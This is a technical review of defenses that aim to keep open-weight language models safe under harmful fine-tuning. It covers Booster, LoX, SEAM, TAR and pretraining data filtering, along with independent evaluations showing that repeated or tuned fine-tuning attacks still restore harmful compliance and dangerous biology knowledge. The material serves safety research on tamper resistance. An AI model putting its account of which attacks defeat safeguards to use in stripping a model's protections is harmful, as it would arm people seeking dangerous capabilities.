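How robust a training method looks depends on the weight changes it is tested against. Random noise almost never moves the weights far in a dangerous direction. Fine-tuning on harmless data can, but only by accident. An attacker can choose the data and settings, run the attack many times and keep the most harmful result.

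### Flattening the loss

Sharpness-aware minimization, the family of methods that includes ASAM, looks for weights w where even the worst small change e does little damage:

minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

At a minimum of L, the worst weight change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For random noise of the same length, the average eigenvalue applies instead, and it is much smaller. Chen and colleagues tried this kind of basin-widening on GPT-2, using random changes in place of the worst one. The worst-case objective also covers the most damaging directions, but only within a distance ρ, and fine-tuning can move the weights much farther. Flatness is therefore most relevant to random noise, which moves the weights only slightly along any one direction.

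A defense called Vaccine applies a similar min-max objective to the model's internal signals, using only harmful requests paired with refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add harmful answers and simulate an attacker's next step. Their objective is

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)],

where f is the loss on refusals, h the loss on harmful answers and g the gradient of h. The bracket measures how much one harmful step of length α would lower the harmful loss. For small α it is about α‖g‖, so Booster flattens the harmful loss in the direction that an attacker would move first.

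Llama 2 7B was trained to refuse, then fine-tuned with LoRA on a sentiment task mixed with harmful examples. The table shows the share of answers that a moderation model judged unsafe.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

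Booster did not reduce accuracy on the sentiment task, but it made safety training take more than three times as long. It worked even better on a Qwen model, where the share of unsafe responses fell from 25.5 to 1.6 percent. Booster barely helped when the harmless part of the data was general instructions instead of a narrow task, cutting the share from 40.7 to 36.7 percent.

The protection weakens as fine-tuning continues, which makes sense because the simulated step is short, with a length of 0.1. If the LoRA matrices cover two weight matrices per layer, a common choice, the formula for AdamW gives a maximum length of about 0.04 per real step. The simulated step then equals two or three real steps of that length, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 2,000 steps. Increasing the simulated length to 0.5 raised the unsafe share from 8.3 to 72.4 percent, perhaps because training became unstable.

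Hossain and colleagues tested Booster against their full range of attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended models' on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. They also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3 8B.

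### Moving farther from the edge

Instead of flattening the surface, a developer can push the model farther in the direction that safety training already took it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this without any further training. With Δ as the alignment update and P_k as the projection onto its first k directions, they set each weight matrix to

W_base + Δ + αP_kΔ.

They trained Llama 2 7B for safety on 65,600 preference examples, then used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which makes the update 2.25 times as long along its six main directions and leaves the other directions unchanged. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests after fine-tuning.

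| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples that change the model's persona | 84.3% | 42.3% |

LoX did little harm to performance in the reported tests. With LoX, accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning was 36.5 percent, compared with 37.1 percent without it, and helpfulness after training on Dolly was slightly higher. A model pushed toward refusing might also refuse more harmless requests, but the attack success rate doesn't measure this.

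Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter region of weight space, but their plot of the ASR along the LoX direction and the average fine-tuning direction mostly shows that the new model is farther from the boundary. In the plot, the original model is in a narrow valley and the new one is on a wide plain. In the two-answer example, raising the log-odds of refusing also makes the loss flatter, but the protection comes from the extra distance.

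LoX does not require the main directions to be exclusive to safety, so it is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that these directions also help a model learn mathematics. But too large an α made the models write nonsense, and this happened at a smaller α when Perin and colleagues extended the whole update instead of a few main directions. For a Mistral model, α could go no higher than 0.5, and LoX only reduced its ASR after training on Alpaca from 69 to 66 percent.

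LoX's effect also depends on the starting model. When the Llama model had been trained on only 22,500 safety examples, LoX cut its ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69 to 56 percent, but the persona examples did more damage with LoX than without it. Longer and faster fine-tuning on Dolly also weakened the protection. Among those runs, the most helpful model with LoX had an ASR of 33 percent, compared with 60 percent for the most helpful one without it.

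### Leaving out the strongest pulls

A company that keeps updating its own model can also change which examples it trains on. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) drop examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then train on those whose gradient norms are closest to the median. By default they keep a fifth of the batch.

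They used LoRA to train three models on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. This is the average ASR across the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random sample | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Average task scores rose by 1.8 and 3.9 points in the Qwen models and hardly changed in the Llama model. The method takes 51 percent more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

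Bach and colleagues argue that examples with large gradients pull the model back toward its pretraining, as in Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity. Models trained on such examples did make predictions closer to the pretrained model's. But answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect, since the examples with large gradients were mostly short answers, and He and colleagues had already found that short examples have large gradients. Training on very short answers may also have inflated the ASR, as it seems to have done in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

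Clipping the gradients to a maximum length gave the first Qwen model an ASR of 31.2 percent, and Bach and colleagues conclude that the content of the examples matters more than the size of their gradients. The clipping result is weak evidence for this, because AdamW's steps hardly depend on gradient size. The random sample is a better control, and it shows that selecting examples helps more than training on less data alone. All of this assumes that whoever does the training wants to keep the refusals.

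### Making harm expensive

Attackers usually want a model that is both compliant and capable. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) introduces SEAM, a training method meant to make that combination hard to reach. SEAM adds the cosine similarity between the gradient from harmful answers and the gradient from ordinary instructions to the training loss. Minimizing this term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that a step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises the loss on ordinary instructions. In terms of sloppy directions, SEAM aims to make the directions that lead to harm stiff for general ability.

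Two more terms raise the loss on harmful answers and train the model to refuse. The gradient of the cosine term involves Hessians, but SEAM estimates it without computing the full matrices, much as one would compute a Hessian–vector product.

The next table shows the results of an attack on Llama 2 7B that used kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training data. Harmfulness is a classifier's score out of 100, and ability is the average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

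| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9% | 26.6% |

At the two highest learning rates, the defended model loses much of its ability, and in the last row it scores close to chance. A harmfulness of zero there means the model is broken, not well behaved. SEAM is designed to cause this collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the cosine term, general ability survived the attacks, so that term causes the collapse.

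The defense can also work without the collapse. In the third row, the model is neither harmful nor badly damaged. The same happened when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest came from Alpaca. Harmfulness was 9.5 instead of 76.6, and ability stayed at 50.8 percent. The other two terms probably account for much of the protection in these cases.

Before an attack, SEAM lowers scores by less than a point on the general benchmarks and by 1.5 points on GSM8K after harmless fine-tuning. The main uncertainty is how far from the released weights it keeps working, because the two gradients oppose each other near those weights but both change as the weights move. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to their method and none succeeded, but they leave stronger attacks and much larger models to future work. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, but they found that SDD,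 another method meant to make a model worse at answering when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, gave almost no protection against their malicious attacks.

### Rehearsing the attack

Booster simulates one harmful step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate whole attacks of 64 steps. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), minimizes

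a E[L_safe(θ + d)] + b L_keep(θ),

where d is the weight change from a simulated attack, E averages over several kinds of attack, and L_keep preserves general ability. L_safe is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. Differentiating through 64 training steps would be very expensive, so TAR treats d as fixed when it computes the gradient.

TAR did much better at restricting knowledge than at preserving refusals. One test measured how well it removed knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The undefended model answered 70.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models with other safeguards averaged more than 60 percent. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, a loss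 of about 30 percent of the model's advantage over guessing.

For refusals, TAR lowered the average attack success rate after five attacks from 72.5 to only 63.9 percent, and the model's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in a released TAR model. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so some of the apparent safety may be lost ability.

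### The same attack, run again

TAR's results on dangerous knowledge did not hold up well either. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. When repeated, each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent at least once. The original numbers were within the range of the new results, so the first evaluation was accurate for the runs it included, but an attacker needs only one run to succeed.

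Small changes in the training settings or software also made attacks more reliable, both on TAR and on another safeguard called RepNoise. The test format affected the results too. One version of TAR seemed to have no knowledge of dangerous biology when it was scored only on which answer letter it favored, but its accuracy was above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers.

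The restricted knowledge also largely returned after fine-tuning on text that did not contain it, so the model still contained that knowledge even when it no longer appeared in the outputs. TAR seems to have disrupted the start of fine-tuning without making the surrounding region of weight space safe.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists. They compare this with the ratings of household safes, some of which certify that an expert with common tools would need more than 15 minutes to break in. A safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning is still useful under this approach, as long as nobody advertises it as protection against attackers.

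Evaluations from 2026 are not much more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two of the defenses, one a variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to below 10 percent, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more. Without defenses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was at least as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter one. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defenses resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers found that the best resist several hundred.

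Testing a model only before and after an attack can hide how long its safeguards lasted, because a safeguard that fails at step 10 and one that fails at step 900 look the same at step 1,000. *TamperTest* instead tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one measure of resistance. It doesn't cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal signals.

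### Knowledge the model never had

A small weight change can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore filters the pretraining data as a safeguard, the approach behind the University of Oxford's 10,000-step result. Filtering doesn't require a flat region or a distant boundary. An attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which takes suitable data and much more training than reversing a refusal.

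Filtering does not protect refusals. Fine-tuning could still make a filtered model comply with requests for harassment or fraud, which need no specialized knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds elsewhere. It only works for knowledge that developers can identify in advance and remove without losing too much useful knowledge.

Even 10,000 steps is not much of a financial barrier. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates their cost at about $200, which is low because the models were small. Each step costs more in a larger model, but a larger model might need fewer steps to learn the missing material. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how this changes with model size.
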